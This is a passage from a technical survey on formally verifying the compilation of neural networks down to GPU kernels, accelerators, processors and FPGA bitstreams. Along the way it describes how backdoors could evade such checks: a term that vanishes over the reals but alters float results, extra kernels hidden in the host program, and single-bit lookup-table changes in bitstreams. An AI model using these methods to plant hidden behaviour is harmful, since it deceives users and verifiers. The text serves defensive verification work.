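These methods could be used for a small network on an ordinary processor if its graph were exported to C. CompCert would remove most of the compiler from the trusted computing base, and a property proved about the C code would hold for the assembly code.

Compiling with CompCert would also prevent changes to the rounding. C treats a + b + c as (a + b) + c, and CompCert's definitions include floating-point rounding, so its theorem doesn't allow the additions to be regrouped. This would rule out TVM's replacement of (0.1·x + 0.3) − 0.1 with 0.1·x + 0.2. At x = 0 in double precision, the first expression gives 0.19999999999999998 and the second gives 0.2. CompCert can still replace x + x with 2·x, because both always give the same result. An attack like the one by Chen and colleagues, which relies on the compiler altering the arithmetic after testing, would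 no longer work at this stage.

The seL4 tool suits quantized networks better than floating-point ones, because its solvers handle integers and memory but not floating-point numbers. It also can't handle nested loops, which is a problem for matrix multiplication. Since the tool checks each function separately, a developer could probably move the inner loop into its own function, as long as GCC didn't inline it.

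Neither method covers the export from graph to C. The exporter decides the order of the additions and how to round the weights, so someone would have to verify the exporter or prove the network's properties again for the C code. A correct compiler would also preserve any backdoor already in the graph. With CompCert, the weights pass through the unverified printer, assembler and linker as tables of constants, but a user could compare those tables with the original weights byte by byte.

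The remaining drawback is speed. In tests by Wang and colleagues, programs compiled with GCC ran in about 80% of the time taken by those compiled with CompCert on average, and a particle simulation ran in only 46% of the time. This slowdown might be acceptable for a small network that controls a vehicle. A large language model normally needs GPUs or other accelerators, and neither CompCert nor the seL4 tool can check code for those.

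## Checking the compilers that turn model graphs into GPU and accelerator code

There seems to be no equivalent of CompCert for GPUs or other accelerators. Researchers have instead built tools that each check one stage of compilation. TorchLean gives the model graph a precise meaning, TensorRight checks rules for rewriting graphs, and Volta compares GPU kernels. Bolt and AccelSync check code for more specialised chips. Each tool covers a different object, so users need some care to work out what the combined results establish.

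### A graph with a definite meaning

ONNX doesn't formally define its operations, so a proof about an ONNX graph depends on how the verifier interprets them. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by bringing the network into the proof assistant Lean. Developers write the network in a PyTorch-like style, and TorchLean turns it into a graph in which every operation has a mathematical definition. Running the network, calculating its gradients and proving bounds on its output all use these definitions, and only the kind of number changes. The neuron from the first section gives 0.35 at the input (1, 1) when the graph uses real numbers. When it uses intervals and both inputs are [0.9, 1.1], the same graph gives [0.275, 0.425], which is 0.35 plus or minus the earlier robustness bound of 0.075. The graph can also run on a bit-level model of 32-bit floating point.

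The researchers proved that the graph's gradients are exact over the real numbers, provided that each operation has a correct derivative rule. They also proved that the translation from program to graph preserves results, but only for a restricted set of programs. They are unusually clear about what else they have not proved:

- A Python script converts ONNX files before Lean sees them, and nobody has verified the script.
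- Some operations have no proved rule for calculating bounds.
- TorchLean can run on a GPU, but it assumes that the GPU kernels agree with its definitions. Tests can support this assumption.
- Nobody has shown that a particular chip's arithmetic matches the 32-bit model.
- To put a network on a small device, someone has to generate C or Rust code from the graph, or run an interpreter for it there, and then connect that program to Lean's definitions.

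TorchLean is also a fairly weak verifier so far. On 30 problems about small networks that read handwritten digits, its own methods proved at most 6 safe, while an outside program found bounds strong enough for 13. TorchLean accepts such outside results only after its own checker has confirmed them. George and colleagues describe the 6 results as verified in Lean, but the checker used Lean's ordinary 64-bit floating-point numbers, and proofs about those numbers in Lean require extra assumptions. The bit-level model would avoid this problem for 32-bit numbers, but one stage of a search for a safe controller took 1,212 seconds with it, compared with 0.015 seconds in PyTorch.

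### Rules for rewriting graphs

A compiler rewrites a graph by replacing groups of operations with faster ones that should give the same result. XLA, the compiler behind Google's JAX framework, has hundreds of these rewrite rules in a component called the algebraic simplifier. Most of them should work for arrays with any number of axes (a list has one axis, a grid has two) and any length along each axis. XLA's developers rely on tests to check the rules.

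A rule can pass every test on lists and still be wrong for grids. Arora, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *TensorRight*, give an example that claims two calculations are equal:

- Keep the first half of the array along every axis. Then set an element to zero if all its indices are 1 or more, counting from 0.
- Keep every second element along every axis. Then set elements to zero in the same way.

One calculation keeps (a, b) from the list (a, b, c, d), and the other keeps (a, c). Both then set the second entry to zero, so both give (a, 0). Given a 4-by-4 grid, each keeps a 2-by-2 grid and sets only its bottom right corner to zero. The top right corner comes from column 1 in one calculation and column 2 in the other (counting from 0), so the results differ.

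TensorRight proves rules for arrays of every size. An SMT solver can treat the lengths of the axes as unknown whole numbers, but it needs a definite number of axes. The TensorRight paper proves that every rule in the tool's language has a limit: if the rule holds for each number of axes up to that limit, it holds for any number. This is because any counterexample with more axes can be reduced to one within the limit. In the example, a mismatch needs one index of 0, so that the element isn't set to zero, and one index of at least 1, so that the two calculations pick different elements. Two axes are enough to supply both, so the limit for this rule is 2, and checking it with two axes exposes the error. TensorRight works out each rule's limit by counting the distinct conditions and array accesses in the rule.

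Of 175 rules from XLA's simplifier, TensorRight could express 121 and proved 115 of those correct, almost all in under a second each. Two earlier tools, TASO and PET, could express only 14 and 18 of the rules, and checked them only for arrays of fixed size. TensorRight can't express operations such as reshape, which depend on how an array is arranged in memory.

TensorRight can also help developers write more general rules. One XLA rule merges two kinds of padding around an image, but only in simple cases. Its developers wrote in a source comment that they had not worked out the general case because it was nontrivial. TensorRight proved the correctness of a version that covers the general case.

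These proofs cover the rules as the researchers rewrote them in TensorRight's language. XLA applies the rules with C++ code, which has to find the right places in the graph and check each rule's conditions. A mistake in that code could produce a wrong graph even if the rule is correct.

### Comparing two GPU kernels

Programmers, compilers and, increasingly, language models write the kernels for the rewritten graph. A fast kernel can look nothing like the operation it carries out. In *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels*, Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues (2026) therefore compare it with a simple reference kernel for the same operation. Their tool, Volta, reads both kernels in PTX, an intermediate assembly language and the lowest level of code that Nvidia documents.

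Their main example is softmax, which language models use to turn a list of scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. For four scores, the formula is

yᵢ = e^(xᵢ) / (e^(x₀) + e^(x₁) + e^(x₂) + e^(x₃))

The reference kernel uses four threads, which run at the same time and share some memory. Thread i calculates e^(xᵢ) and writes it to a shared array. It then waits at a barrier, a point that no thread may pass until all have reached it. Finally, it adds up the four stored values and divides its own by the total.

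The fast kernel comes from FlashAttention, a widely used method for speeding up language models, and needs no shared array. Each thread reads the scores one by one, keeping the largest so far, m, and a running total, d. Whenever m grows, the thread rescales d to match.

Volta runs each kernel on symbols instead of numbers. For the fast kernel, it gets the following, once products such as e^a·e^b have become e^(a+b):

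| Score read | Largest so far | Running total d |
|---|---|---|
| x₀ | x₀ | 1 |
| x₁ | M₁ = max(x₀, x₁) | e^(x₀−M₁) + e^(x₁−M₁) |
| x₂ | M₂ = max(M₁, x₂) | e^(x₀−M₂) + e^(x₁−M₂) + e^(x₂−M₂) |
| x₃ | M₃ = max(M₂, x₃) | e^(x₀−M₃) + e^(x₁−M₃) + e^(x₂−M₃) + e^(x₃−M₃) |

The first output is then e^(x₀−M₃)/d. The reference kernel gives e^(x₀)/S, where S is the sum in the softmax formula. To compare the two fractions, Volta can multiply each numerator by the other denominator. Both products come to

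e^(2x₀−M₃) + e^(x₀+x₁−M₃) + e^(x₀+x₂−M₃) + e^(x₀+x₃−M₃)

so the two outputs are equal for all real inputs. The other three outputs work the same way.

A theorem in the paper makes this way of comparing formulas reliable. It covers expressions of the form p₁e^(h₁) + … + pₙe^(hₙ), where every p and h is a polynomial and no two h's differ only by a constant. Such an expression is zero for all inputs only if every p is zero, so Volta can subtract one formula from the other, collect matching terms and check whether anything is left. The general-purpose solver Z3 couldn't settle the same question for three FlashAttention kernels, even with a rule for multiplying exponentials.

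#### Why one order of threads is enough

The softmax formulas came from running the threads in one order, but a GPU can run them in a huge number of orders. If the reference kernel had no barrier, thread 0 might read thread 1's value before thread 1 had written it. This would be a data race, in which two threads use the same memory location, at least one of them writes to it, and nothing determines which goes first.

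Volta checks for races as it runs. It takes the threads in turn and runs each until it finishes or reaches a barrier, recording every read and write of shared memory. If two threads conflict with no barrier between them, Volta rejects the kernel. If it finds no race, then running the threads in any order leads to the same formulas, by a theorem that Driscoll and colleagues checked in the proof assistant Agda. It also follows that if one order gets stuck at a barrier, all of them do.

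The theorem requires that the data never determine which instructions a thread runs or which memory it uses. Most matrix multiplication and attention kernels meet this condition. Volta rejects kernels that don't, so it can't check ones that sort values or pick the largest few, as mixture-of-experts language models do to choose which parts of the network to run.

#### What Volta found

Volta accepted kernels for matrix multiplication, convolution and several versions of attention. Checking the formulas took less than three minutes in every case. One of the kernels was a convolution that Stanford researchers had generated with language models over 13 rounds of optimisation. It ran about 1.8 times as fast as PyTorch's. Three others were matrix multiplications written by Claude Code.

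Volta rejected three of the seven kernels in a well-known Nvidia tutorial on adding up arrays. These kernels can pass every test on an old GPU, but they contain races because they rely on certain groups of threads always moving in step, which newer GPUs no longer guarantee.

Volta's main limits are that it requires all array sizes in advance and compares only one thread block, a group of threads that computes one piece of the output. In the test of 4,096-by-4,096 matrix multiplication, each block computed a 64-by-64 piece, so Volta checked one block out of 4,096. This is reasonable if the blocks differ only in which data they use, but an attacker could write a kernel that behaves incorrectly only in a block Volta doesn't check. Checking all the blocks at about two minutes each would take roughly six days on one processor core, although the work is easy to split across cores.

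Nvidia's closed tools must also translate PTX into the machine instructions that the GPU runs. Volta therefore removes the programmer, language model or compiler that wrote the kernel from the trusted computing base, but leaves Nvidia's translation step in it.

### Matching a layer to an accelerator's loops

Some accelerators carry out a whole layer of a network in response to a few commands. The compiler has to recognise the layer in the model and replace it with the right commands. *Verification of Compiler-to-Accelerator Mappings for Machine Learning Accelerators* (Gaonkar, He and colleagues, 2026) presents Bolt, a method for proving such a replacement correct by comparing the original code with a formal description of what the chip does when it receives the commands.

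The hardest example is a linear layer, which multiplies inputs by weights and adds a constant, on FlexASR, an open-source accelerator for speech recognition. The compiler's version is a few lines, but the chip's version has 28 loops because the chip divides the work among parallel units and moves data between several memories.

Bolt has three steps. To see how they work in a smaller case, suppose a program adds up eight products, w₀x₀ to w₇x₇, on a chip with four multipliers.

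1. Align the loops. The program has one loop over eight products, but the chip makes two rounds of four. The user rewrites the program's loop as two nested loops, with i = 4u + j, where u counts the rounds and j the multipliers.
2. Relate the data. The chip might keep the inputs for each multiplier in a separate memory. The user then states that xᵢ in the program is the value at position u in memory j.
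3. Verify the pair. Bolt combines the two versions into one program, and Z3 checks that if their data match before a round, they still match after it.

For the linear layer, the combined program has 29 loops, nested up to seven deep. Gaonkar and colleagues also verified pooling on FlexASR and two forms of convolution on another accelerator, HLSCNN. They know of no other tool that has handled loops this complex.

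People still do much of the work. Aligning the linear layer took a user 29 rewriting steps. Users must also describe how the data correspond and add some of the facts that Z3 needs. A mistake in these facts is harmless because it makes the proof fail, but a false rewriting rule could let Bolt accept a wrong replacement.

The proof also holds only for the array sizes the user chooses. Memory addresses often involve one size multiplied by another, and such products are hard for solvers to handle when both sizes are unknown. Bolt therefore replaces the sizes with specific numbers before it calls Z3. Verifying the linear layer with reduced sizes took 104 seconds. As with Küchler and colleagues' checker, a deployment that uses several sizes would need a proof for each.

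Bolt doesn't model the chip's number formats either. FlexASR uses an unusual format called AdaptivFloat, and Bolt treats AdaptivFloat multiplication as an unknown function that always gives the same output for the same inputs. To make the two versions comparable, a rewriting rule replaces ordinary multiplication in the program with the chip's multiplication, even though only the chip's multiplication rounds. The proof shows that the chip applies the intended operations to the intended data, but not how close the answer is to the exact one.

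### Missing synchronization

Bolt assumes that the chip's code has no data races. *AccelSync* (An, Wang and Qian, 2026) can check for them on Huawei's Ascend 910B2 and Cambricon's MLU370, accelerators whose separate units for vectors, matrices and single numbers run at the same time and share memory.

Their example is again a softmax kernel. The vector unit finds the largest score and writes it to memory, and the scalar unit then reads it. If the code doesn't make the scalar unit wait for the write, it may read an old value. Developers can easily miss this bug in testing, because a simulation on an ordinary computer runs the operations one after another.

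AccelSync lists every read and write in a kernel and works out from the manufacturer's documentation which ones must happen in order. It reports any case where one unit reads what another has written without a guarantee that the write comes first. It doesn't check what the kernel computes, so a kernel that adds where it should multiply would pass.

An and colleagues found problems in 3 of 6,292 kernels from Huawei's library and in 23 of 120 kernels written by language models. The comparison is a little unfair to the language models, since Huawei had presumably tested its kernels before release. It is unclear how often the problems cause wrong answers. When one type of synchronization was missing, the researchers saw outputs vary on a real Ascend chip, but they couldn't reproduce this after a driver upgrade.

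### Do the checks join up?

No model could pass through all five tools today, if only because they support different hardware:

| Tool | Object it checks | Hardware | Numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| TorchLean | Graph in Lean | None in particular | Reals, intervals or a model of 32-bit floats |
| TensorRight | Rules transcribed from XLA | None in particular | Integers and reals |
| Volta | One thread block of two kernels in PTX | Nvidia GPUs | Reals |
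| Bolt | Program fragment and model of the chip | FlexASR, HLSCNN | Unknown functions |
| AccelSync | Order of reads and writes in a kernel | Ascend 910B2, MLU370 | None |

TorchLean, TensorRight and Volta together would come closest to a chain of checks for a model that XLA compiles for an Nvidia GPU, but several connections in that chain have no check.

TorchLean and TensorRight each define the graph's operations separately. If their definitions differ, for example in how a convolution handles the edge of an image, both proofs can be correct and the compiled code can still lack a property that was proved about the model. Someone would have to prove that the definitions match and check the C++ code in XLA that applies the rules.

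Volta shows that a fast kernel matches a reference kernel, but not that the reference kernel matches the model's graph. The reference can be short enough for a person to read in the original CUDA code, but Nvidia's compiler may have produced the PTX for both kernels, and a malicious compiler could put the same backdoor in each. Volta already derives a formula for every output, so it might be better to compare that formula directly with TorchLean's definition of the operation. Nobody seems to have tried this.

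Finally, an ordinary program on the main processor decides which kernels run, in what order and on which parts of memory. None of the tools checks this program. If it gave a kernel the wrong input, the network's answer would be wrong even if every kernel were correct. The program would also be a good place to hide a backdoor like ImpNet's. Each operation that the backdoor added to the graph would get its own kernel, and each kernel could match a reference. Only a comparison of the whole compiled program with the original graph would reveal the extra kernels.

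#### What equality over the reals leaves out

Driscoll and colleagues sensibly use real numbers, because optimised kernels usually reorder additions and a tool that required identical floating-point results would reject nearly all of them.

But the ignored differences aren't always small. In single precision, e^x becomes too large to represent once x passes about 88.7. Given the scores (100, 0, 0, 0), the reference softmax kernel divides infinity by infinity, and its first output is "not a number". The FlashAttention kernel correctly gives almost exactly 1. Volta reports the two kernels as equivalent. Here the optimisation removes an error, but Volta would also approve the reverse change, which would introduce one.

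Volta also treats a conversion between number formats as having no effect on the value. It would therefore accept a kernel that rounds its running total to 16 bits after every addition as a replacement for one that keeps the total in 32 bits.

An attacker could exploit this deliberately by adding the term

1000·(((x + 2^24) − 2^24) − x)

to an output. Over the reals the term is always 0, so it would disappear when Volta simplified the formula. In single precision, it is 0 at x = 2 but −1000 at x = 1. The attack by Chen and colleagues relies on the same gap between exact and rounded arithmetic, though in a subtler way.

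Equality over the reals does have the advantage that checks can be chained. If a graph equals a rewritten graph, and the rewritten graph equals a set of kernels, then the original graph equals the kernels. Approximate equality is harder to chain because small errors add up from stage to stage. A sensible plan would be to prove every stage over the reals, then bound the rounding error once, for the final program. Murray's certifier already does something like the second step for small networks.

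It is uncertain whether such limits would be useful for large models. Driscoll and colleagues think they would not be, because contrived inputs can make the error from reordering enormous. Murray's results are more encouraging, but only for 32-bit networks.

### Projects that cover several stages

A 2026 project shows how far a connected proof can extend and how loose bounds on rounding error can be. Verified Deep Learning with Lean 4's *On Verification* describes a system that trains neural networks using code tied to proofs. The system represents each calculation as a data structure in Lean. One function gives the structure's mathematical meaning, and Lean checks that this meaning equals the exact gradient. Another function prints the same structure in StableHLO, a language for neural network programs that is built on MLIR, a framework many compilers share. IREE, an open-source compiler,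 then turns the StableHLO code into a GPU program.

The design removes the usual gap between a proof and a separately written exporter, because both start from the same data structure. It covers complete training steps for two image networks, ViT-Tiny and ConvNeXt-T. The gradient proofs for functions with corners, such as ReLU, exclude inputs exactly at the corner. The project still trusts the printer, because StableHLO has no formal definition to check the printed text against. It also trusts IREE, and tests the compiled code against a separate NumPy calculation, with results that agree to about one part in a million.

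For a small digit classifier, the project also proved that rounding could move the network's scores by at most 5,100. The largest error in an actual run was 0.000016. A limit that loose gives almost no information about which digit the network will choose. Verified Deep Learning with Lean 4 cites this gap as a reason to calculate limits afterward for particular runs, instead of in advance for every possible input.

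Another approach is to design the compiler so that its steps are easy to check. Gaonkar and colleagues describe a recent compiler for coarse-grained reconfigurable arrays, which are chips made of many small programmable units. It translates a network in a series of small steps and records its decisions, such as where it places each value in memory. A checker then uses these records to check each step by translation validation. Bolt has no such records, which is one reason it needs so much help from its users. However, Bolt can check code for an accelerator that already exists, while this compiler works only with the kind of chip it was designed for.

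For ordinary processors, Lean may offer a shorter route, because TorchLean's graphs and CompCert4Lean, the translated C compiler from the previous section, are both in Lean. If someone wrote a program that turned TorchLean graphs into C and proved it correct, that proof could be combined with the compiler's to cover every step from the graph to assembly code. The combined proof would have to show that TorchLean's 32-bit arithmetic matches the compiler's, but it wouldn't need to ignore rounding, because both define rounding exactly. Nobody seems to have built this yet, and it would suit small networks far better than large language models.

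## Small systems proved from program to processor

The tools for GPUs and accelerators each check one stage of compilation and leave gaps between stages. For a few very small computers, researchers have closed those gaps with a single theorem that covers every stage from what a program should do to the processor's circuit. These results are good evidence on whether the joint model of software and hardware that Childress and colleagues propose could work, although researchers didn't build these computers for neural networks.

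### CakeML on the Silver processor

CakeML is a functional programming language. Its developers proved its compiler correct in the proof assistant HOL, but the theorem stopped at machine code and assumed the processor and operating system behave as expected. In *Verified Compilation on a Verified Processor* (2019), Lööw, Kumar and colleagues replaced much of that assumption with proofs. They designed a simple 32-bit processor, Silver, and proved its circuit correct down to Verilog, a standard language for describing circuits.

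One of their test programs counts the words in a text. The theorem about it assumes that:

- the text is no longer than about 5 MB;
- the program, the text and the code for reading and writing start out in the right places in memory;
- the memory and the other hardware around the processor behave as modelled.

Under these assumptions, the processor halts for good after some number of clock cycles, and its output by then is the beginning of the correct answer. If the program ended with exit code 0, which signals success, the output is the whole answer.

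The theorem guarantees only "the beginning" because the program may run out of memory. When the researchers first ran programs on Silver, a start-up check failed because they had arranged the memory slightly wrongly. The compiler's theorem allowed this failure because it counted as running out of memory. The researchers have since changed the start-up code so that it can't fail in this way.

#### Where the two proofs meet

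The compiler proof and the processor proof meet at the instruction set, the list of instructions that the processor accepts and the effect of each. Lööw and colleagues define it as a function called Next, which takes the state of the machine (its memory, registers and current position in the program) and returns the state after one instruction. The compiler's theorem guarantees that applying Next over and over to the compiled program produces only permitted behaviour. The processor's theorem is roughly

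∀k ∃m: circuit after m clock cycles = Nextᵏ(initial state)

where Nextᵏ means k instructions in a row, and the equals sign covers everything that a program can observe. Because both theorems use the same Next, they combine into one.

The circuit uses more clock cycles than it executes instructions, partly because it has to wait for memory. If the first three instructions took 5, 9 and 5 cycles, the circuit would match Next at cycles 5, 14 and 19, and the theorem would not cover cycle 10. The claim that a program has "halted for good" covers every later cycle, so the researchers had to prove separately that nothing visible changes after the program finishes.

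The researchers also had to prove what the compiler's theorem had assumed. The hardest part was proving that each system call, such as reading the input, does what CakeML's library expects. An operating system normally provides these calls, but Silver runs without one, so they wrote the calls in machine code and proved each one correct. In doing so, they found that part of the old assumption, about how addresses line up in memory, was inconsistent. This assumption had been in CakeML's main theorem without anyone noticing the problem, and a theorem with an inconsistent assumption applies to no machine. Audits of machine-written proofs, like the one that found 1,091 empty statements in CompCert4Lean, check for the same kind of mistake.

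#### On the board

Lööw and colleagues ran Silver on a PYNQ-Z1, a board with an FPGA and an ordinary ARM processor. The ARM processor ran Linux, loaded Silver's bitstream onto the FPGA, put the program into memory and handled the text output. The trusted computing base therefore includes Linux and a Python script, though the researchers say they chose this arrangement for convenience and could remove much of it with little effort. It also includes the definition of Verilog, hand-written Verilog that connects Silver to the board, the FPGA itself, and Vivado, the FPGA maker's software that turns Verilog into a bitstream.

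Silver is very slow. Sorting a file of 1,000 lines took a few seconds. The CakeML compiler also ran on Silver, with its own end-to-end theorem, but took about four hours to compile a one-line program, which takes two or three seconds on a modern Intel processor. Silver isn't pipelined, meaning it finishes each instruction before it starts the next, and it has no floating-point instructions.

The quantized neuron from the first section would suit Silver well, since it needs only small integers. Someone could write it in CakeML, prove its robustness there, and extend that proof to the Verilog circuit.

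### A light bulb on a network

Unlike a word-counting program, many controllers run until someone switches them off. In *Integration Verification Across Software and Hardware for a Simple Embedded System*, Erbsen, Gruetter and colleagues (2021) proved a theorem about one such device, which receives messages over a network and turns a lamp on or off. They represented its application, drivers, compiler and processor as one mathematical object in Coq (now Rocq). The processor uses RISC-V, an open instruction set used by many commercial chips.

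The theorem concerns the device's trace, the record of everything the processor reads from and writes to the hardware attached to it. A trace is good if the lamp does what the messages command. According to the project's code repository, mit-plv's *bedrock2*, the compiler proof uses an invariant to handle a program that never ends. The invariant is a statement about the machine that is true at the start, stays true after every instruction, and implies that the trace so far is good.

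It is difficult to find an invariant that holds after every instruction. "The program has dealt with every message" fails as soon as a message arrives. The proof instead uses the invariant that the machine is a finite number of steps away from completing a pass through its main loop in a good state. That number can vary, so a long message may take more steps than a short one.

The light bulb's processor and compiler used separate definitions of RISC-V, one convenient for hardware and the other for software, and the researchers proved that the two match. Nobody has proved that the definitions of graph operations in TorchLean and TensorRight match.

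The proof does not cover the network card, which could report a command that nobody sent. It also does not cover the translation of the processor's Coq design into Verilog through another hardware language, Bluespec, whereas Silver's proof covers the Verilog itself. The light bulb's processor is more advanced than Silver, however, because it has a four-stage pipeline that works on several instructions at once. The source language is C-like but has only one data type, the machine word, and doesn't allow recursion.

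Chlipala, Erbsen and colleagues (2020) explained in *The Verified IoT Lightbulb* that the group started from a commercial chip and GCC and replaced one piece at a time with a verified one. Erbsen calls the whole effort "several-year, several-person" in *Foundational Integration Verification of Diverse Software and Hardware Components*, a thesis that covers this work and related projects.

The successor is a server that changes one stored bit when it receives a network message authenticated with public-key cryptography. Erbsen, Philipoom and colleagues (2024), in *Foundational Integration Verification of a Cryptographic Server*, proved all the software on it correct. Their methods ranged from computer algebra to proofs about hand-written machine code, and their productivity varied widely from one method to another. The final theorem's statement involves only machine code, network packets and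 the mathematics of elliptic curves, so a reader can check it without understanding the compilers or the tools in between. The theorem includes a fixed limit on memory use, which rules out the exception in Silver's theorem, but it does not cover a processor.

### From a program or Verilog to a netlist

Silver's proof ends at Verilog, which Vivado then turns into a bitstream. Lutsig, a compiler that Lööw published in 2021 and proved correct in HOL, can do the first part of this work. It turns a subset of Verilog into a netlist of the cells that certain FPGAs contain. Most of these cells are lookup tables, small memories that store an output for each combination of a few input bits. Anything proved about the Verilog then also holds for the netlist. Unverified tools still have to turn the netlist into a bitstream.

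Vericert, which Herklotz, Pollard and colleagues presented in the same year, removes the processor instead. It extends CompCert to compile a C program into a Verilog circuit that performs only that program's calculation. Braibant and Chlipala (2013), in *Formal Verification of Hardware Synthesis*, had pointed out that ordinary tools for this kind of translation offer no formal guarantee, so a proof about the source may not apply to the circuit. Vericert provides the guarantee for integer programs, but not for floating-point ones. Its circuits ran at about half the speed of those from an unverified tool, or about a tenth if the program used division.

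| System | Proof starts from | Proof ends at |
|---|---|---|
| CakeML on Silver | Specification of the program | Verilog |
| Light bulb | Specification of the trace | Processor design in Coq |
| Cryptographic server | Specification of the trace | RISC-V machine code |
| Vericert | C | Verilog |
| Lutsig | Verilog | Netlist of FPGA cells |

Vericert and Lutsig together would nearly connect a C version of the neuron to a netlist. Vericert's definition of Verilog is based on earlier work by Lööw and Myreen. But Vericert is verified in Coq and Lutsig in HOL, so someone would have to show that their two definitions of Verilog agree. Vericert's output would also have to stay within the subset of Verilog that Lutsig accepts.

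An SMT solver can do part of the same job. FPGAs contain ready-made multiplier blocks that would suit the neuron and have many settings. Lakeroad, the tool in *FPGA Technology Mapping Using Sketch-Guided Program Synthesis* (2024), treats the settings as unknowns and uses solvers to find values that make the block's output equal to the design's. For designs that take several clock cycles, the outputs must match at each of a fixed number of cycles.

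Some recent projects prove the program correct but use ordinary tools to translate it. *Proof2Silicon* (2025) starts from verified programs in the language Dafny and converts them to Python, then to C, then to an FPGA circuit. About 30% of the verified programs could not be fully converted, mostly because they used features such as recursion that have no fixed circuit. For the rest, the original proof doesn't cover the conversions. *CktFormalizer* (2026) has language models write circuits in Lean, where they can also prove that a circuit matches its specification, but it relies on simulation for the later stages. In one set of tests, about one in eight of the designs that had worked in simulation failed after other tools turned them into gates. A proof about the Lean version would not have shown whether the tools, the designs or the test set-up caused the failures.

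### One model or several joined proofs

Childress and colleagues want to encode a network and an accelerator's netlist as one set of constraints and have an SMT solver prove them equivalent. The light bulb shows that software and hardware can be modelled together, but its developers proved each part against a definition shared with the adjacent part instead of giving a solver the whole model at once. They can therefore improve the compiler without redoing the processor proof.

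A single set of constraints would grow very quickly, because a solver usually reasons about a running circuit by copying it once per clock cycle. For a 10,000-gate processor at 100 MHz, one second of running would need 10^12 copies of gates. Lööw and colleagues avoided this with induction, since a circuit that handles any single instruction correctly also handles any number of them. Solvers can still help inside such a proof by checking one multiplying block, as Lakeroad does, or one pass through a loop, as Bolt does.

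The proposed equivalence would also be false for most networks, because a circuit that rounds doesn't give the same results as a graph over the real numbers, as the neuron's 0.35 and 0.348 show. The constraints would have to start from a quantized graph or require only that the difference stay below a limit.

A workable version would therefore start with a quantized network, prove each type of layer correct on the circuit once, and join the layers by induction. The result would still be a joint theorem about software and hardware. Existing methods seem sufficient to prove it for a small integer network on an FPGA, at least down to the netlist.

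### What stands in the way of larger systems

Silver fits on an FPGA with about 53,000 lookup tables. Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, announced in 2024, have 208 billion transistors, and AMD's graphics driver for Linux has millions of lines of code, although many are automatically generated lists of hardware registers. The difference in verification difficulty is smaller than the difference in size, because a GPU repeats the same units many times and a proof has to cover each kind of unit only once.

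The effort of writing proofs used to be the obvious obstacle, but AI is removing it. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes how researchers used AI agents to verify xv6, a small Unix-like teaching kernel with 6,657 lines of C and assembly. The work took 102 days, including developing the method, and uncovered 11 bugs in xv6. One of the final theorems establishes limits on what can appear on the screen when a user types a series of "echo" commands. The proofs about applications alone run to 127,841 lines, about three times the size of the original CompCert.

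People still have to read what the agents proved. *From Rocq to Metal* (Bergeron and Gorna, 2026) suggests that for firmware written by AI, reviewing theorem statements can replace reviewing code. This saves work only if the statement and its definitions are much shorter than the code. One of the xv6 theorems depends on 630 definitions totaling 4,627 lines, about 70% of the kernel's length. Reviewers still have to read these definitions, though they may be easier to read than kernel code and many theorems can share them.

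Silver and the light bulb each run one program on one processor core, whereas the xv6 proof covers several cores, interrupts, and devices that write to memory on their own. The xv6 result makes concurrency look less difficult than it did. The step from xv6 to a GPU is still large, because a GPU runs thousands of threads under looser rules about when one thread's writes become visible to another.

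Nearly every system described here lacks floating point, mainly because its developers didn't need it. Chip makers have proved floating-point circuits correct since the 1990s. GPUs are harder because manufacturers don't fully document how their matrix units round, so outsiders lack a full definition to base proofs on.

Closed processor designs are the hardest obstacle to overcome, because a proof about a circuit requires a description of it. Open designs remove this obstacle. Researchers from Oxford and Cambridge proved that CHERIoT-Ibex, Microsoft's open-source 32-bit processor for embedded devices, behaves as the official machine-readable definition of RISC-V requires, according to Design & Reuse's *Groundbreaking Formal Verification Further Enhances the Quality of CHERIoT-Ibex*. Vijayaraghavan (2025) presented unfinished work on a combined proof for a similar processor and its operating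 system in *Rigorous Hardware Software Codesign for Secure Compartmentalization on Embedded Devices*.

The xv6 proof uses the same official definition, so a program proof and a processor proof could in principle be joined there, as they are at Silver's Next. The xv6 and CHERIoT-Ibex proofs don't fit together, because xv6 needs a 64-bit processor with virtual memory, which CHERIoT-Ibex is not. The CHERIoT-Ibex proof was also produced with a commercial tool, Cadence's Jasper, whose results Rocq can't check. A neural network running on a small open processor could avoid the first problem, since it needs neither an operating system like xv6 nor virtual memory.

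## Checking FPGA configuration files against the circuit design

The proofs about Silver end at Verilog, and Lutsig's end at a netlist. In both cases, the FPGA maker's software then produces the bitstream. This last part is difficult to check because FPGA makers generally keep the bitstream format secret.

### From circuit source to bitstream

An FPGA is mostly a grid of small logic blocks with programmable wiring between them. As Jin, Gohil and colleagues explain in *Security of Cloud FPGAs* (2020), the blocks contain lookup tables and flip-flops (cells that each store one bit), and switch boxes connect the blocks to one another. Building a bitstream takes four steps:

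1. Synthesis turns the circuit source, written in a language such as Verilog, into a netlist of the kinds of cell that the chip contains.
2. Placement gives each cell a position on the chip.
3. Routing chooses the switches that will connect the cells.
4. Bit generation writes all these choices into one file of zeros and ones.

A lookup table with two inputs stores four bits, one for each combination of the inputs. The quantized neuron's ReLU could use such tables. In the usual binary format, a negative number has a sign bit of 1. To replace negative sums with zero, the circuit lets each bit of the sum through only if the sign bit is 0:

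| Bit of the sum | Sign bit | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

The bitstream has to record the last column, 0010. The routing program may swap the two input wires to make routing easier, but it then also reorders the column to 0100, so the circuit still does the same thing. A column of 0011 would describe a circuit that ignores the sign bit. Suppose an attacker changes that one bit, turning 0010 into 0011, in the table that handles the sum's 4096s digit. When the sum is −1, which this format writes as all ones, the neuron outputs 4096 units, or about 0.161, instead of 0.

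Anyone who could read the file would spot this change easily. However, *SoK* (Karadağ, Klix and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 187 papers on hardware reverse engineering, reports that vendors typically don't disclose which bits control which parts of the chip. Researchers find out by building a small design, changing one element, building it again and comparing the bits. Newer vendor tools make this harder because they no longer let users control each element separately.

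### A change at bit generation

Krieg, Wolf and Jantsch (2016), in *Malicious LUT* (lookup table), showed that a malicious change can escape checks on every file except the bitstream. In their demonstration, the compromised design behaves exactly as its source specifies in every intermediate file, so it passes simulation and formal equivalence checks. The change takes effect only when the build software writes the bitstream, and it is always active from then on.

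A tester is unlikely to trigger ImpNet's backdoor because it activates only on a particular input. This one takes effect only at a certain step in the build, which testers who work with the earlier files never reach. Testing the finished chip could reveal the change, but only if the tests happen to cover the behaviour it affects.

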